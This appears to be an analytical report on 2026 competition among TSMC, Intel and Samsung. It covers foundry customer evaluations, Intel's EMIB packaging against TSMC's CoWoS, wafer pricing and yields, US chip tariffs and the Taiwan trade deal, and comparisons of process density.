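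Lee reports that Google and Amazon were considering Samsung in December because TSMC's 2nm capacity was short, which suggests that Google had not signed by then. In July there were reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, might have Samsung manufacture its own AI chips. Samsung declined to discuss its customers when Nam asked. A company making its first chip has no TSMC layout to port, so Samsung would be at less of a disadvantage with Anthropic than with Google or AMD. But a first chip takes years to design, so Anthropic would be unlikely to need many wafers before the end of the decade.

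### Why evaluating a process costs little

The broadest list of possible customers comes from the investment bank Piper Sandler. In a September 2026 note, its analysts said that Amazon, Apple, AMD, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Qualcomm and Tesla were evaluating Intel's 14A, according to TechSpot's *Amazon, Apple, AMD, Google, Tesla, Microsoft, Nvidia, and Qualcomm are all reportedly*. They saw improving technical results and thought customers also wanted more production outside Taiwan. They believed TSMC had sold all its advanced capacity through 2028. Of these companies, only Tesla had announced a commitment, its cooperation with Intel on Terafab. Mujtaba counted this as a win for 14A in *Winning Tesla With 14A Is A Big Boost For Intel's Foundry Business*, although no wafer order was public.

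To evaluate a process, a small team runs pieces of an existing chip, such as a processor core or a block of memory, through the models in the foundry's design kit and compares the predicted speed, power use and area with TSMC's. If the results look good, the designer can put test circuits on a shared wafer, where several companies split the cost of the masks. The evaluation might cost a few million dollars, or tens of millions if it is thorough and includes several test chips. Porting a large AI chip probably costs between $100 million and a few hundred million.

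A company that spends billions of dollars a year on wafers would be careless not to check the alternatives, even if it thought a switch very unlikely. News that a designer is evaluating 14A is therefore only weak evidence that it will place an order. Suppose one large designer in ten will eventually buy 14A wafers, and that every buyer evaluates the process first. If eight in ten of the designers that will never buy also evaluate it, learning that a designer is evaluating 14A raises the chance of an order from 10% to only about 12%. These numbers are invented, but the near-universal interest Piper Sandler describes suggests that the real effect is also small.

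Expensive steps are more informative. A designer that tapes out a full product has usually spent most of the cost of porting it, and one that pays in advance for capacity loses money if it withdraws. The foundry's spending can also be a clue. Piper Sandler estimated that machines for 20,000 wafer starts a month of 14A would cost about $10 billion, and Intel's nearly finished Fab 62 building in Arizona still needed equipment. Orders for those machines would show that Intel expected to sell the output, though perhaps to its own product groups, which have already committed to 14A.

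The analysts thought Intel had to sign a large outside customer by early 2027 to support its planned increase in 14A production in 2028. Even if a customer signs on time, its chips will probably enter production well after that increase starts, and Intel's own chips will have to fill the plant until then.

### Looking elsewhere as a bargaining tool

A designer can gain from evaluating Intel or Samsung even if it never leaves TSMC, because working test chips from either company make a threat to leave more believable and so give the designer more bargaining power. For example, a designer might spend $10 billion a year at TSMC and $20 million on an evaluation. If the evaluation gives it a one-in-four chance of a 1% price cut, the expected saving in the first year is $25 million, which covers the cost of the evaluation.

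Designers could use talks with Intel and Samsung to press TSMC for a firmer promise of future capacity, which in 2026 was probably worth more to them than a lower price. A threat to leave at once would have had little force, because TSMC could resell any wafer that a customer gave up. A threat to leave in 2029 or 2030 carries more weight, because TSMC has to decide years ahead how many plants to build, and one built for a departed customer could stand half empty. C.C. Wei's change of tone about competitors during the year is consistent with such pressure. However, demand explains most of the new construction, and there is no public evidence that any designer won better terms this way.

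The tactic can also backfire. TSMC decides who gets scarce wafers, so a customer that seems to be leaving may fear getting fewer. Designers therefore want TSMC to know about their other options without offending it publicly, and a report citing unnamed sources is a good way to do that. Such reports could also come from Intel and Samsung, which look more attractive when famous companies seem interested, or from suppliers of equipment and materials, which hear about plans early.

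Bargaining does not explain all of the interest, because some companies have put in more effort than a bluff usually involves. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, attended the ceremony with Samsung in person, and The Wall Street Journal's sources described an agreement with Apple after more than a year of hard negotiation.

### Deutsche Bank's guesses, eleven months later

In a January note, Deutsche Bank named Qualcomm and AMD as the designers most likely to choose Samsung. Both have since confirmed talks, but neither had announced a 2nm order by December. The bank also said Apple was evaluating Intel, and within four months The Wall Street Journal reported a preliminary deal.

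The bank said Broadcom was evaluating Intel, but Broadcom's only public agreement is with Samsung, and it is not on Piper Sandler's list for 14A. The bank also expected MediaTek to look for alternatives, but MediaTek is not on that list or on Nikkei's list of companies dealing with Samsung. Nvidia has a chip at Samsung only because of Groq.

The analysts expected designers to look first at Samsung's Taylor plant. Tesla had already chosen it when their note appeared, and by the autumn Samsung had reportedly assigned all the capacity of the first plant there. The analysts' view that Samsung had better prospects than Intel also rests largely on Tesla. The two foundries are much closer in new business announced during 2026. Samsung has Faraday and two memoranda, while Intel has Socionext and one unnamed customer. If that customer is Apple, Intel will have won the more important order.

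## Using Intel for packaging while TSMC makes the wafers

A chip designer can keep TSMC as its wafer supplier and hire Intel only for packaging, which Intel sells as a separate service. TSMC makes the dies and ships them to Intel, which joins them with memory in one package. Intel offers to combine dies "from any foundry", according to its *Accelerating AI and HPC with advanced technologies*. It had already combined TSMC's dies with its own in Ponte Vecchio, a data-centre graphics chip.

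Using Intel only for packaging avoids most of the work of porting a chip to another process. The die stays on TSMC's process, so the designer keeps its standard cells, on-chip memory and power wiring. The designer still has to match the die's solder contacts to Intel's package, so it normally chooses the packaging before tape-out.

### What advanced packaging does for an AI accelerator

An AI accelerator spends much of its time fetching data, and ordinary memory on a circuit board is too slow to keep it supplied. Designers instead use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks several memory dies and exchanges data with the processor over many wires. A stack of HBM4, the 2026 generation, has 2,048 data connections, twice as many as HBM3. At 12 gigabits a second each, they carry about 3 terabytes a second.

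The base of an ordinary package, called the substrate, is a small circuit board made of organic material. Its wires are too coarse to fit that many connections along the edge of a die. Advanced packaging adds much finer wiring, usually on silicon, between the processor and the memory. It also lets a designer join several large dies into one accelerator, so the total area can exceed the limit of about 800 square millimetres for a single die.

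### How CoWoS and EMIB differ

In CoWoS-S, the original form of TSMC's CoWoS packaging, all the dies sit on one large sheet of silicon, the interposer. *Intel's EMIB packaging gains traction* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) gives the interposer's maximum size as 3.3 reticles. A reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure. For bigger packages TSMC offers CoWoS-L, whose interposer is a sheet of fine wiring containing small silicon bridges. Google's two latest generations of TPU use CoWoS-L.

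Intel's EMIB has no interposer. Its silicon bridges sit in the substrate itself, which carries everything else.

#### Cost

Interposers are large rectangles cut from round wafers, so a lot of material at the edges goes to waste. Intel says EMIB uses about 90% of the material and interposer packaging about 60%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs* (2026). Analysts at Bernstein estimated that EMIB costs a few hundred dollars per chip, compared with $900 to $1,000 for CoWoS on a processor like Nvidia's Rubin. They warned that Intel had no production record with outside customers to support the figure.

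A lower yield could cancel the saving. The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo put the yield of EMIB-T, the newest version, at 90% in validation tests, while TSMC was aiming for about 98% on its 5.5-reticle CoWoS, according to TrendForce's *Intel’s EMIB Reportedly Gains Traction at Google, Meta* (2026). Kuo added that going from 90% to 98% is much harder than reaching 90%. If EMIB costs $300 and CoWoS $950, and each failed package ruins the dies and memory in it, then at those yields EMIB would cost more per working accelerator whenever the dies and memory cost more than about $7,000, which is plausible for the largest accelerators. Intel can reduce the loss by finding faulty substrates before attaching anything to them.

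#### Maximum size

On 4 December 2026, Intel said it had begun early production of a package measuring about 120 by 120 millimetres, with nine reticles of silicon. Lee Seok-hee, who runs Intel's packaging business, said no other company had started making packages that size, according to Kwon Seo-ah's *Intel completes HBM validation with three memory makers* (iNews24, 2026). But *Intel’s 120 mm AI package makes room for memory from three suppliers* (GeekRadar, 2026) notes that Intel counts the combined area of the dies, while TSMC counts the area of the interposer. Intel's nine reticles and TSMC's 5.5 are therefore not directly comparable.

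Both companies plan larger packages. Intel is aiming for more than 12 reticles in 2028, and TSMC for about 14 between 2028 and the end of the decade.

Large packages tend to bend as they heat and cool, which moves the tiny contacts out of line. Intel showed a test package of 240 by 240 millimetres at a 2026 industry conference, and *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026) describes it as badly warped. CoWoS-L has had similar trouble. Nvidia lost some of its early Blackwell chips, reportedly because parts of the package expanded by different amounts. EMIB may warp less because it has no large interposer adding to the strain, but no outside customer has yet tested that in volume production.

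#### Density of connections

EMIB's connections are very dense where two dies meet. In Granite Rapids, an Intel server processor, the contacts above the bridges are 45 micrometres apart. Intel has tested a spacing of about 35 micrometres in EMIB-T, but only on a package with two reticles of silicon. The tighter spacing fits 65% more contacts into the same area.

With EMIB, dies that are not neighbours must communicate through the substrate's coarser wires or across several bridges. CoWoS-L can use its interposer for these longer connections. In I-Connect007's *AI Boom Drives Demand for Ultra-Large Packaging*, TrendForce says EMIB has less bandwidth and slightly longer delays than CoWoS, and expects EMIB to appeal more to companies with custom AI chips than to makers of graphics processors.

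#### EMIB-T and high-bandwidth memory

In the older version of EMIB, current cannot pass through the bridge, so it takes a longer path around and loses voltage. The newer HBM4 memory makes this worse because it draws more current and needs additional power wires beside the bridge.

EMIB-T adds vertical metal connections through the bridge, so current can come straight up from below. Intel says these connections reduce the voltage loss by 68% to 80%. Intel also built small capacitors into the bridge, which store charge and smooth out sudden changes in demand for current. In Intel's simulations with HBM4E, the next version of the memory, signals stayed readable at up to 16 gigabits a second per wire.

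In June 2026, SK hynix, the largest maker of HBM, was still testing whether its memory worked reliably in Intel's packages. By December, Intel had validated HBM from SK hynix, Samsung and Micron for its nine-reticle package, though each finished accelerator will still need its own tests. Ahmad and colleagues call EMIB-T the most credible alternative to CoWoS for large accelerators, but say TSMC is ahead in building capacitors, voltage regulators and active circuits into the package.

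| | CoWoS-S | CoWoS-L | EMIB-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer between dies and substrate | One sheet of silicon | Sheet of fine wiring with silicon bridges | None; the bridges are in the substrate |
| Size | Interposer up to 3.3 reticles | Interposer of 5.5 reticles in production | Nine reticles of dies in early production |
| Wiring between distant dies | Fine | Fairly fine | Coarse |
| Estimated cost per chip | No estimate | $900 to $1,000 | A few hundred dollars, based on EMIB in general |
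| Yield | No figure | Target of about 98% | About 90% in validation |

### Microsoft, Amazon and an unnamed customer

Microsoft is the first outside company to disclose that its own chips will use EMIB. Microsoft and Intel (2026) announced this on 18 November as part of a long-term agreement on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Rojas notes that they did not name the chip or give a production date or price. Microsoft also had another reason to sign, since the agreement secures it several years of Xeon server processors.

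Amazon's use of Intel's packaging is less clear. SemiAnalysis wrote in March that Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPU were adopting EMIB "to different degrees". *Intel strengthens advanced packaging for AI* (Kwon Dong-jun, 2026) reports that Intel, at the December briefing, named Amazon's cloud division, Cisco and Microsoft as companies that had adopted its advanced packaging. This confirms that Amazon is a customer, but not that the product is Trainium.

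Intel also has an unnamed first customer for EMIB-T, and that company has taped out its design. Intel has started making the first packages and plans to raise output in 2027. It has shipped more than 150 million units with its older packaging methods, but Tom's Hardware found in June that no named outside AI customer was yet in volume production with them.

According to TrendForce, Lip-Bu Tan said in May that some customers were paying in advance for substrates, which were scarce. Prepayment is better evidence of demand than an evaluation.

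### What Google ordered

On 8 June 2026, The Information reported that Google had ordered more than 3 million TPUs from Intel for 2028. Reuters repeated the story using the word "manufacture", but said it could not verify it (The Standard, *Alphabet taps Intel to make three million in house chips*). Intel's shares rose more than 13% before the market opened. Two days later, TechNews reported that Wall Street analysts disagreed about whether Google had ordered wafers or packaging.

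The order was almost certainly for packaging alone. It came after Google spent months testing Intel's packaging, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Quartz (2026). It also matches an earlier report in the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times, which Mujtaba relays in *Google Is Reportedly A Major Intel Foundry Customer*. Intel would use EMIB to package a TPU code-named Humufish, according to that report, and Google would have about 3.5 million units by the end of 2028. Some reports call this chip TPU v8e and others TPU v9, so readers could mistake one Intel deal for two.

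The date also fits packaging better. If Google began moving a design to Intel's process in June 2026, the design would not reach full volume until 2029 at the earliest, by C.C. Wei's estimate. A June order for 18A wafers would also conflict with Tan's statement in November that Intel had just signed its first 18A customer. Google could be that customer, but no one has reported that, and neither company has confirmed the June order.

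The order would be large for Intel even if it covered only packaging. At $300 to $500 each, 3 million packages would bring in $0.9 billion to $1.5 billion. Intel's foundry earned $411 million from all its outside customers in the third quarter of 2026. In March, David Zinsner said that Intel was close to signing packaging deals worth billions of dollars a year, and an order of this size could be one of them.

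The order would also free a good deal of packaging capacity at TSMC. Commercial Times expected 160,000 CoWoS wafers to yield 3.2 million of Google's current TPUs, or 20 per wafer. At that rate, packaging 3 million TPUs at TSMC would take 150,000 wafers.

### Whether packaging or wafers limit supply

Packaging chips at Intel does not increase the supply of leading-edge wafers. SemiAnalysis estimated that about 109,000 N3 wafers would make 1.5 million of Google's seventh-generation TPUs. If the 2028 chip needs as much silicon, Google's order would require about 220,000 wafers, which TSMC would still have to make. That is half the number of N3 wafers that SemiAnalysis expected all phone chips to use in 2026.

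In March 2026, SemiAnalysis judged that wafers had become a tighter constraint than TSMC's CoWoS packaging, and that the CoWoS shortage was easing. Tom's Hardware reported in June that CoWoS was sold out through 2027. Both accounts can be right, because TSMC plans its packaging capacity to match the N3 wafers it expects to have, so that packaging lines don't stand idle. Wafer and packaging capacity can therefore be full at the same time, and adding packaging elsewhere would not produce many more chips.

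An individual chip designer can still be short of packaging. Nvidia accounted for about 60% of CoWoS demand in 2026, and Broadcom and AMD for another 26%. A smaller customer that had secured wafers but not enough CoWoS could get more finished chips by using Intel for packaging. Tom's Hardware suggests that Google may have been unable to get enough CoWoS for its next TPU. TSMC's customers can also send work to packaging companies such as ASE and Amkor. Nvidia used Amkor for some of its older H200 chips.

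The balance between wafer and packaging supply could change again by 2028, when all of TSMC's new N3 plants should be running. TSMC plans to expand CoWoS capacity by more than 60% by 2027. If wafer output still grows faster than packaging, Intel's packaging lines would add to the total supply of accelerators. Intel plans to invest about $2.7 billion in packaging equipment in Penang, Malaysia, over two years from 2027. Mark Gardner, an Intel packaging executive, said in March that the company was not short of capacity, according to TrendForce. A shortage of substrates is a bigger risk, since EMIB needs especially large and complicated ones.

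In December 2025, wafers from TSMC's Arizona plant still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, according to 3D InCites (2025). Intel's agreement with Amkor to offer EMIB more widely could let some designers have their chips both made and packaged in the United States.

### Whether packaging leads to wafer orders

Intel hopes that packaging customers will later buy wafers. Tom's Hardware notes that Google can get to know Intel's foundry through packaging without relying on its manufacturing processes. Google can also see whether Intel delivers on time. Intel's EMIB packaging lets a designer move to Intel's wafers in stages, starting with a less demanding die, as in the plan reported for Nvidia's Feynman.

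Nvidia provides the best evidence for such a link. TrendForce's *Intel Foundry Gains Momentum as Google Reportedly Orders 3M TPUs* (2026) reports that in June Nvidia was studying whether Intel could package four graphics dies as one processor, and was also trying out 18A on test wafers shared with other companies. This account is thirdhand, and Nvidia had placed no order for either. It also describes Nvidia evaluating both at the same time, not moving from packaging to wafers.

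The evidence so far is mostly against the idea that packaging customers will go on to order wafers from Intel. According to Chen's forum summary in *Morgan Stanley reports Intel 18A yield at 50%*, a Morgan Stanley report found extremely strong demand for Intel's EMIB packaging but limited progress in winning foundry customers. Amazon and Cisco use Intel's packaging, but neither has announced a production order for 18A wafers. Using Intel's packaging also teaches a designer little about 18A's yield or how hard it is to design for backside power. By solving a designer's packaging problem, Intel makes it easier for that designer to keep its wafers at TSMC.

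Zinsner said that many customers had previously come to Intel because TSMC's CoWoS capacity was full, but that the business fell short of its potential. In remarks published by Wccftech, he said TSMC "did a very good job increasing CoWoS capacity", while Intel "probably underperformed a little bit" with Foveros, its method of stacking dies. He described the newer talks as more strategic.

Any wafer orders that follow may come too late for the current shortage. EMIB-T will not be in large-scale production until 2027, and Google's order is for 2028. If a designer waited for those results before starting to port a chip, it would first reach full-volume production at Intel between about 2031 and 2033, based on Wei's figure of three to five years.

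## Price, tariffs and government ownership as reasons to switch

A designer that began moving a chip to Intel or Samsung in 2026 might not reach full volume there until TSMC could supply enough wafers again. The designer would then need another reason to switch, such as cheaper wafers, lower tariffs, better relations with the US government or less dependence on Taiwan.

### What TSMC and Samsung charge

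Foundries negotiate wafer prices in private, so the published figures come from analysts and the trade press. Dong Jing's Wallstreetcn article *Following Samsung, TSMC to raise prices on all processes by 10–15%?* puts the starting price of an N2 wafer at $30,000, 10% to 20% more than an N3 wafer. That implies about $25,000 to $27,000 for N3.

TSMC reportedly planned to raise its prices for advanced process nodes by up to 10% for 2026, partly to pay for new plants, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly raise quotes on advanced process nodes*. Further increases followed during the shortage. The table combines Dong's figures with those in TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Plans Up to 10% Price Hikes in 2027* (2026), which relays a Nikkei report.

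| Wafers | Reported increase | Date |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, some N3 orders | Up to 15% | Second half of 2026 |
| TSMC, N2, N3 and 5nm-class | Another 5% to 10% | By early 2027 |
| TSMC, high-performance computing orders above the agreed volume | A further 10% to 15% | 2027 |
| Samsung, 4nm and 5nm | 10% to 15% | July 2026 |
| Samsung, 8nm | Nearly 10% | July 2026 |

A customer that paid the full N3 increase in 2026 and the next one in 2027 would pay 21% to 27% more in total, before any surcharge. For makers of AI accelerators, this increase is small relative to the price of their products. If an N3 wafer costs $26,000 and yields 39 working dies of the largest size, each die costs about $670. A 25% increase would add less than $170 to a product that sells for tens of thousands of dollars.

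Price matters more to phone makers. According to TrendForce, the Chinese site MyDrivers estimated that higher prices and the move to N2 could together add $10 to $20 to the cost of each Apple A20 Pro processor. Across 100 million phones, that would be $1 billion to $2 billion.

TSMC has also reportedly tightened its payment terms. Each customer now has a credit limit and must pay cash for any part of an order that exceeds it, according to TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026). A young AI company with little cash might mind this more than the wafer price.

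Higher prices at TSMC do not necessarily make its competitors relatively cheaper. Samsung raised its own prices, and Li (2026) describes discussion of whether Intel could do the same in *TSMC raises 2027 chip prices, giving Intel fresh pricing room*. J.P. Morgan's analysts doubted that Intel would gain many foundry customers from TSMC's increases, because they expected TSMC to keep its technical lead with its A16 and A14 processes.

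### How a low yield cancels a discount

In the autumn of 2025, the trade press reported that Samsung had cut its price for a 2nm wafer to about $20,000, a third less than TSMC's. Samsung badly needed customers then, but it has since reportedly assigned all the capacity of its first Taylor plant, so a chip designer asking for a quote at the end of 2026 would probably get a smaller discount.

Suppose TSMC charges $30,000 for a wafer with 100 dies, and 75% of them work. Each working die then costs $400. If Samsung charges 25% less, or $22,500, for a wafer with the same number of dies, but only 50% of them work, each working die costs $450, which is 12.5% more. Samsung would need a yield of just over 56% to match TSMC's price per working die.

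At the reported price of $20,000 a wafer, Samsung could match TSMC's cost per working chip with a 50% yield, assuming TSMC's yield is 75%. Samsung's reported 2nm yields in 2026 are around that level at the lower end.

The difference grows with die size. If the two yields are for a phone chip of 150 square millimetres and defects occur at random, the same processes would yield about 46% and 16% on a 400-square-millimetre die. A working Samsung chip would cost more than twice as much as TSMC's, even with the 25% discount. Spare circuits would narrow the gap, but a discount that suits a phone chip may be far too small for an AI accelerator.

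The designer also has to recover the cost of the port. If the yields were equal and Samsung charged $10,000 less per wafer, a $200 million port would pay for itself after 20,000 wafers, or about 5 million phone-sized chips at a 60% yield. Apple or Qualcomm could use that many in months, but a small designer might never need that many. A foundry eager to win a customer can offer to charge only for working dies, which means the foundry takes on the risk of a poor yield.

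### The US duty on advanced chips

On 14 January 2026, President Trump signed a proclamation that put a 25% duty on certain advanced chips from the next day (*Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*, Federal Register, 2026). He used Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president tax imports if the Department of Commerce finds that they threaten national security.

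The US tariff covers only logic chips within certain ranges of performance and memory bandwidth, and some products that contain them, according to Stan's *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (2026). It exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, repairs, public bodies, consumer products and civil industry.

The data-centre exemption removes most of the tariff incentive to move AI chips away from TSMC. Importers paid hardly any of the tariff on the $143.2 billion of processing units that entered the United States in the first half of 2026 (Hsiao, 2026, *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*). A 25% tariff on all of them would have come to about $36 billion.

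The exemption could end. The proclamation required the Department of Commerce to report on data-centre chips by 1 July so that Trump could decide whether to change the duty, but the department had not published a report by late August. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group whose members have an interest in a high figure, estimated that ending the exemption would cost the American economy about $90 billion a year.

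The proclamation also describes a possible second phase, with broader tariffs and relief for companies that invest in American chip production. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in September that companies producing in the United States would not pay tariffs and that others should expect to, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). Lee Min-hyung (2026) reports in *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* that after a ceremony for TSMC's Arizona expansion in early December, Trump threatened companies without American plants with tariffs of up to 300%, depending on the industry.

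The US Trade Representative has separately proposed duties of up to 25% on Korean goods, citing excess manufacturing capacity. Ahn Young-kook (2026) reports in ETNews' *Chips and cars named for overcapacity but left out of the tariffs* that chips are exempt because Section 232 already covers them. The proposal would therefore not raise the price of Samsung's Korean wafers for American customers, but a broader Section 232 tariff could.

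### The import quotas for Taiwanese companies

The United States and Taiwan reached a trade agreement on 15 January 2026, the day after Trump signed the proclamation. Taiwanese companies are to invest at least $250 billion in American production, and Taiwan is to guarantee at least another $250 billion in credit, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Fact Sheet*. In return, the agreement limits what Taiwanese chipmakers with American projects would pay under future Section 232 tariffs. USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* confirmed the preferential treatment in February.

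While a Taiwanese company is building a new plant in the United States, it can import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity without paying Section 232 duties, and it pays a reduced rate on imports above that limit. Once the plant is finished, the limit falls to 1.5 times its capacity.

For example, if TSMC builds a plant for 20,000 wafers a month and officials measure capacity in wafers, it can import the chips from 50,000 wafers a month duty-free during construction. After the plant opens, it can import the chips from 30,000 wafers a month duty-free and make another 20,000 wafers a month in the United States. Its American customers can therefore still get the chips from 50,000 wafers a month without the duty, and each new plant increases that total.

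A designer can therefore avoid a future tariff without leaving TSMC. It can use wafers from Arizona, where TSMC already makes 4nm-class chips and plans to start N3 in the third quarter of 2027, or Taiwanese wafers imported within the quota. The tariff is a reason to switch to Intel or Samsung only if the designer needs more wafers than these two sources can supply.

The agreement also gives TSMC a strong reason to keep building in the United States. In *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026), the U.S. Department of Commerce attributes TSMC's July decision to raise its planned American investment to $265 billion to the agreement. Stimson (2026) reports in *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment* that C.C. Wei announced another $100 billion on 4 December, which could bring the total to $365 billion. Reports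 differ on that total.

A cautious chip designer may still doubt that the quotas will last. The same agreement capped the general US tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15%, but that tariff lost its legal basis within months. The United States replaced it with a 10% duty under another law on 24 July, according to TechNews' *US Section 301 tariffs take effect on the 24th* (2026). Taiwanese analysts expected little effect on advanced chips.

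### The US government's stake in Intel

In August 2025, the US government agreed to pay $8.9 billion for 433.3 million Intel shares, or 9.9% of the company. The price was $20.47 a share, about 17% below that day's closing price of $24.80, according to CRN's *Intel's US Equity Deal*. The government used money already committed to Intel, made up of $5.7 billion in unpaid CHIPS Act grants and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme for making secure chips for the American military, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Government Takes 9.9% Stake in Intel in $8.9 Billion Deal*.

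The government's stake is passive, according to Intel's announcement on Business Wire. The government gets no board seat or special right to information, and agreed to vote with Intel's board on matters that need shareholder approval, with limited exceptions. It also has a five-year right to buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share, which it can use only if Intel's ownership of its foundry business falls below 51%, GovCon Wire reports. In return for the shares, the government released Intel from its obligations under the original grant agreement, except those for Secure Enclave, according to an Intel filing (2025).

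### Nvidia's stake in Intel

Nvidia announced in September 2025 that it would buy $5 billion of Intel shares at $23.28 each, a stake of roughly 4%, and completed the purchase in December. The two companies also agreed to develop products together, with Intel designing server processors for Nvidia's AI systems and PC chips that combine Intel's processors with Nvidia's graphics.

Neither investment requires the investor to order wafers from Intel. Secure Enclave brings Intel some defence work, and Nvidia's purchases of finished Intel processors could help fill Intel's plants. But Nvidia can keep making all its accelerators at TSMC and still benefit if Intel's shares rise.

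### Official pressure to use Intel

Some evidence, mostly from unnamed sources, suggests that the US government has pressed companies to help Intel. In March 2025, Reuters reported that TSMC had proposed to Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom a joint venture to run Intel's plants, after the Trump administration asked TSMC to help Intel recover. Nothing came of the plan. The report that the White House pressed Apple during tariff talks to use Intel also relies on unnamed sources, though it is consistent with Trump's public statement in June that Apple would work with Intel.

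Apple would have had good reason to listen. It put its tariff costs at $1.1 billion in one quarter of 2025, several times what porting one chip would probably cost. If ordering from Intel helped Apple keep a tariff exemption, it could save the company money even if the wafers were more expensive.

The US government now sets chip tariffs while owning part of Intel, which could gain from them, so designers may take its requests more seriously even if it never makes an explicit threat. No published rule requires designers to use Intel, and the planned tariff relief would also reward American production by TSMC and Samsung.

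### Whether the backing makes Intel a safer supplier

Chip designers depend on a foundry for a decade or more after choosing it, so they want to know it will survive. The U.S. government's stake in Intel offers some reassurance, because the government would lose money and credibility if Intel failed, and its right to buy more shares cheaply discourages Intel from selling the foundry. Nvidia's investment gave Intel more cash and gave another large company an interest in Intel's recovery.

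The government's $8.9 billion is only about as much as Intel Foundry lost in the four quarters to September 2026. Intel later raised $23 billion by selling shares, more than it received from the government and Nvidia together.

TechRepublic's *US Government Secures 10% Stake in Intel in an Unprecedented Deal* quotes a filing in which Intel warned investors that the government's stake reduces other shareholders' voting rights and may limit future transactions that would benefit them. Intel also warned that the stake could hurt its sales abroad, limit its access to new subsidies and expose it to political scrutiny.

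The government's right to buy more Intel shares has another drawback for customers, because it makes fully separating the foundry from Intel more expensive. After a separation, the foundry would no longer belong to a competitor of AMD.

Political support may also end before a new customer needs it. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and by Wei's estimate a designer that chose Intel in 2026 would reach full volume between 2029 and 2031. The next administration could sell the shares or lose interest in Intel. Neither investor can do much about 18A's yield, which matters more to a designer than who owns the company. The backing makes Intel's foundry less likely to close, but it is little evidence that the foundry will deliver good chips on time.

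### Depending less on Taiwan

China claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force. A blockade or a major earthquake could also stop the island's chip exports. The United States has few plants that could replace that supply. Its share of the world's wafer production fell from 37% in 1990 to less than 10% in 2024, according to the Department of Commerce. The January proclamation says that the country uses about a quarter of the world's chips and fully makes only about 10% of those it needs.

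TSMC's Arizona plants reduce but do not remove this risk. The company develops its processes in Taiwan and introduces them there first. By the time N3 production starts in Arizona, TSMC will have been making N2 wafers in Taiwan for almost two years. Intel's 18A plants and Samsung's Taylor plant are in the United States. Samsung's Korean plants would protect a designer from a blockade of Taiwan, though not from a wider war in the region.

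The value of a second foundry depends on how many chips it could make in an emergency. Suppose a designer earns $10 billion a year from chips made in Taiwan and sees a 2% annual chance of a year-long halt. Its expected loss is $200 million a year. If Intel could make a tenth of those chips during a halt, the expected saving would be $20 million a year, and spending $200 million to move the designs to Intel would take ten years to pay for itself. A designer with ten times the profit would recover the same cost in one year, so this protection is probably worth most to the largest designers. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the much higher prices that the remaining chips would sell for during a halt.

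It would also have to be in place beforehand. If Taiwan's exports stopped, every designer would want wafers from Intel and Samsung at once, and only those with finished designs and reserved capacity there could get them quickly. Intel would be short of chips too, because it relies on TSMC. Dong reports that Intel plans to buy more N2-family wafers from TSMC for its Nova Lake desktop processors.

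## How much of TSMC's leading-edge output the two could replace

At the end of 2028, the capacity that Intel and Samsung have for outside customers could be enough to replace about 4% to 18% of the chips TSMC makes with N3 and N2. Few designs will be ready for those lines by then, so the two will probably replace somewhere from under 1% to about 6% in 2028. These ranges are rough because none of the three companies publishes yields or wafer starts for individual processes. The biggest unknowns are how fast Samsung fills its Taylor plant and how many wafers Intel keeps for itself.

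### How the four processes compare

TechInsights estimated how densely each process can pack transistors, using papers the foundries presented at engineering conferences. *Intel's 18A and TSMC's N2 process nodes compared*, from Tom's Hardware, lists the estimates, which cover only the densest type of logic cell.

| | TSMC N3 | TSMC N2 | Intel 18A | Samsung SF2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Million transistors per mm², densest logic | Below about 272 (inferred) | 313 | 238 | 231 |
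| Smallest memory cell, µm² | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.021 | No figure |
| Speed gain at the same power | No figure | 15% over N3 | 18% to 25% over Intel 3 | 5% over Samsung's second 3nm version |
| Power saving at the same speed | No figure | 30% against N3 | 36% to 38% against Intel 3 | 8% better efficiency than Samsung's second 3nm version |
| Power wiring | Front | Front | Back | Front |

The N3 density is an estimate based on N2's figure of 313. TSMC's Geoffrey Yeap wrote in a conference paper that N2 increases chip density by more than 15%, according to Lapedus in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*. If the densest logic improved by the same amount from N3 to N2, N3's figure would be below 313 ÷ 1.15, or about 272. It may be lower still, because the 15% applies to whole chips, which include memory and analogue circuits that shrink less than logic.

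A 2025 leak gave much lower densities, 236 for N2 and 184 for 18A, according to TrendForce's *Rapidus 2HP Reportedly Surpasses Intel 18A Logic Density* (2025). The two sources probably count transistors differently, but the ratio is similar in both, with 18A at 76% of N2's density by TechInsights' estimate and 78% by the leak. All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* warns that such figures depend strongly on the assumed mix of cells. Fast processors use many larger cells, and nobody outside the foundries has compared those directly. Backside power also lets designers fill more of an 18A chip's area, which a cell-by-cell count doesn't include.

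Intel's 18A and TSMC's N2 are more evenly matched in the density of on-chip memory. IEEE Spectrum's *Intel, Synopsys, TSMC All Unveil Record Memory Densities* (2025) reports that both reached 38.1 megabits per square millimetre, with cells of 0.021 square micrometres. Cells of that size with nothing between them would give 47.6 megabits, so the circuits that read and write the memory take up about a fifth of the area. N2's cell is the same size as N3's, so TSMC increased the density by shrinking those circuits. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's N2 process has a major advantage over Intel's 18A* had reported a much lower density for 18A, about 31.8 megabits, but that figure came from an early programme for a 2025 conference, before the companies presented their results.

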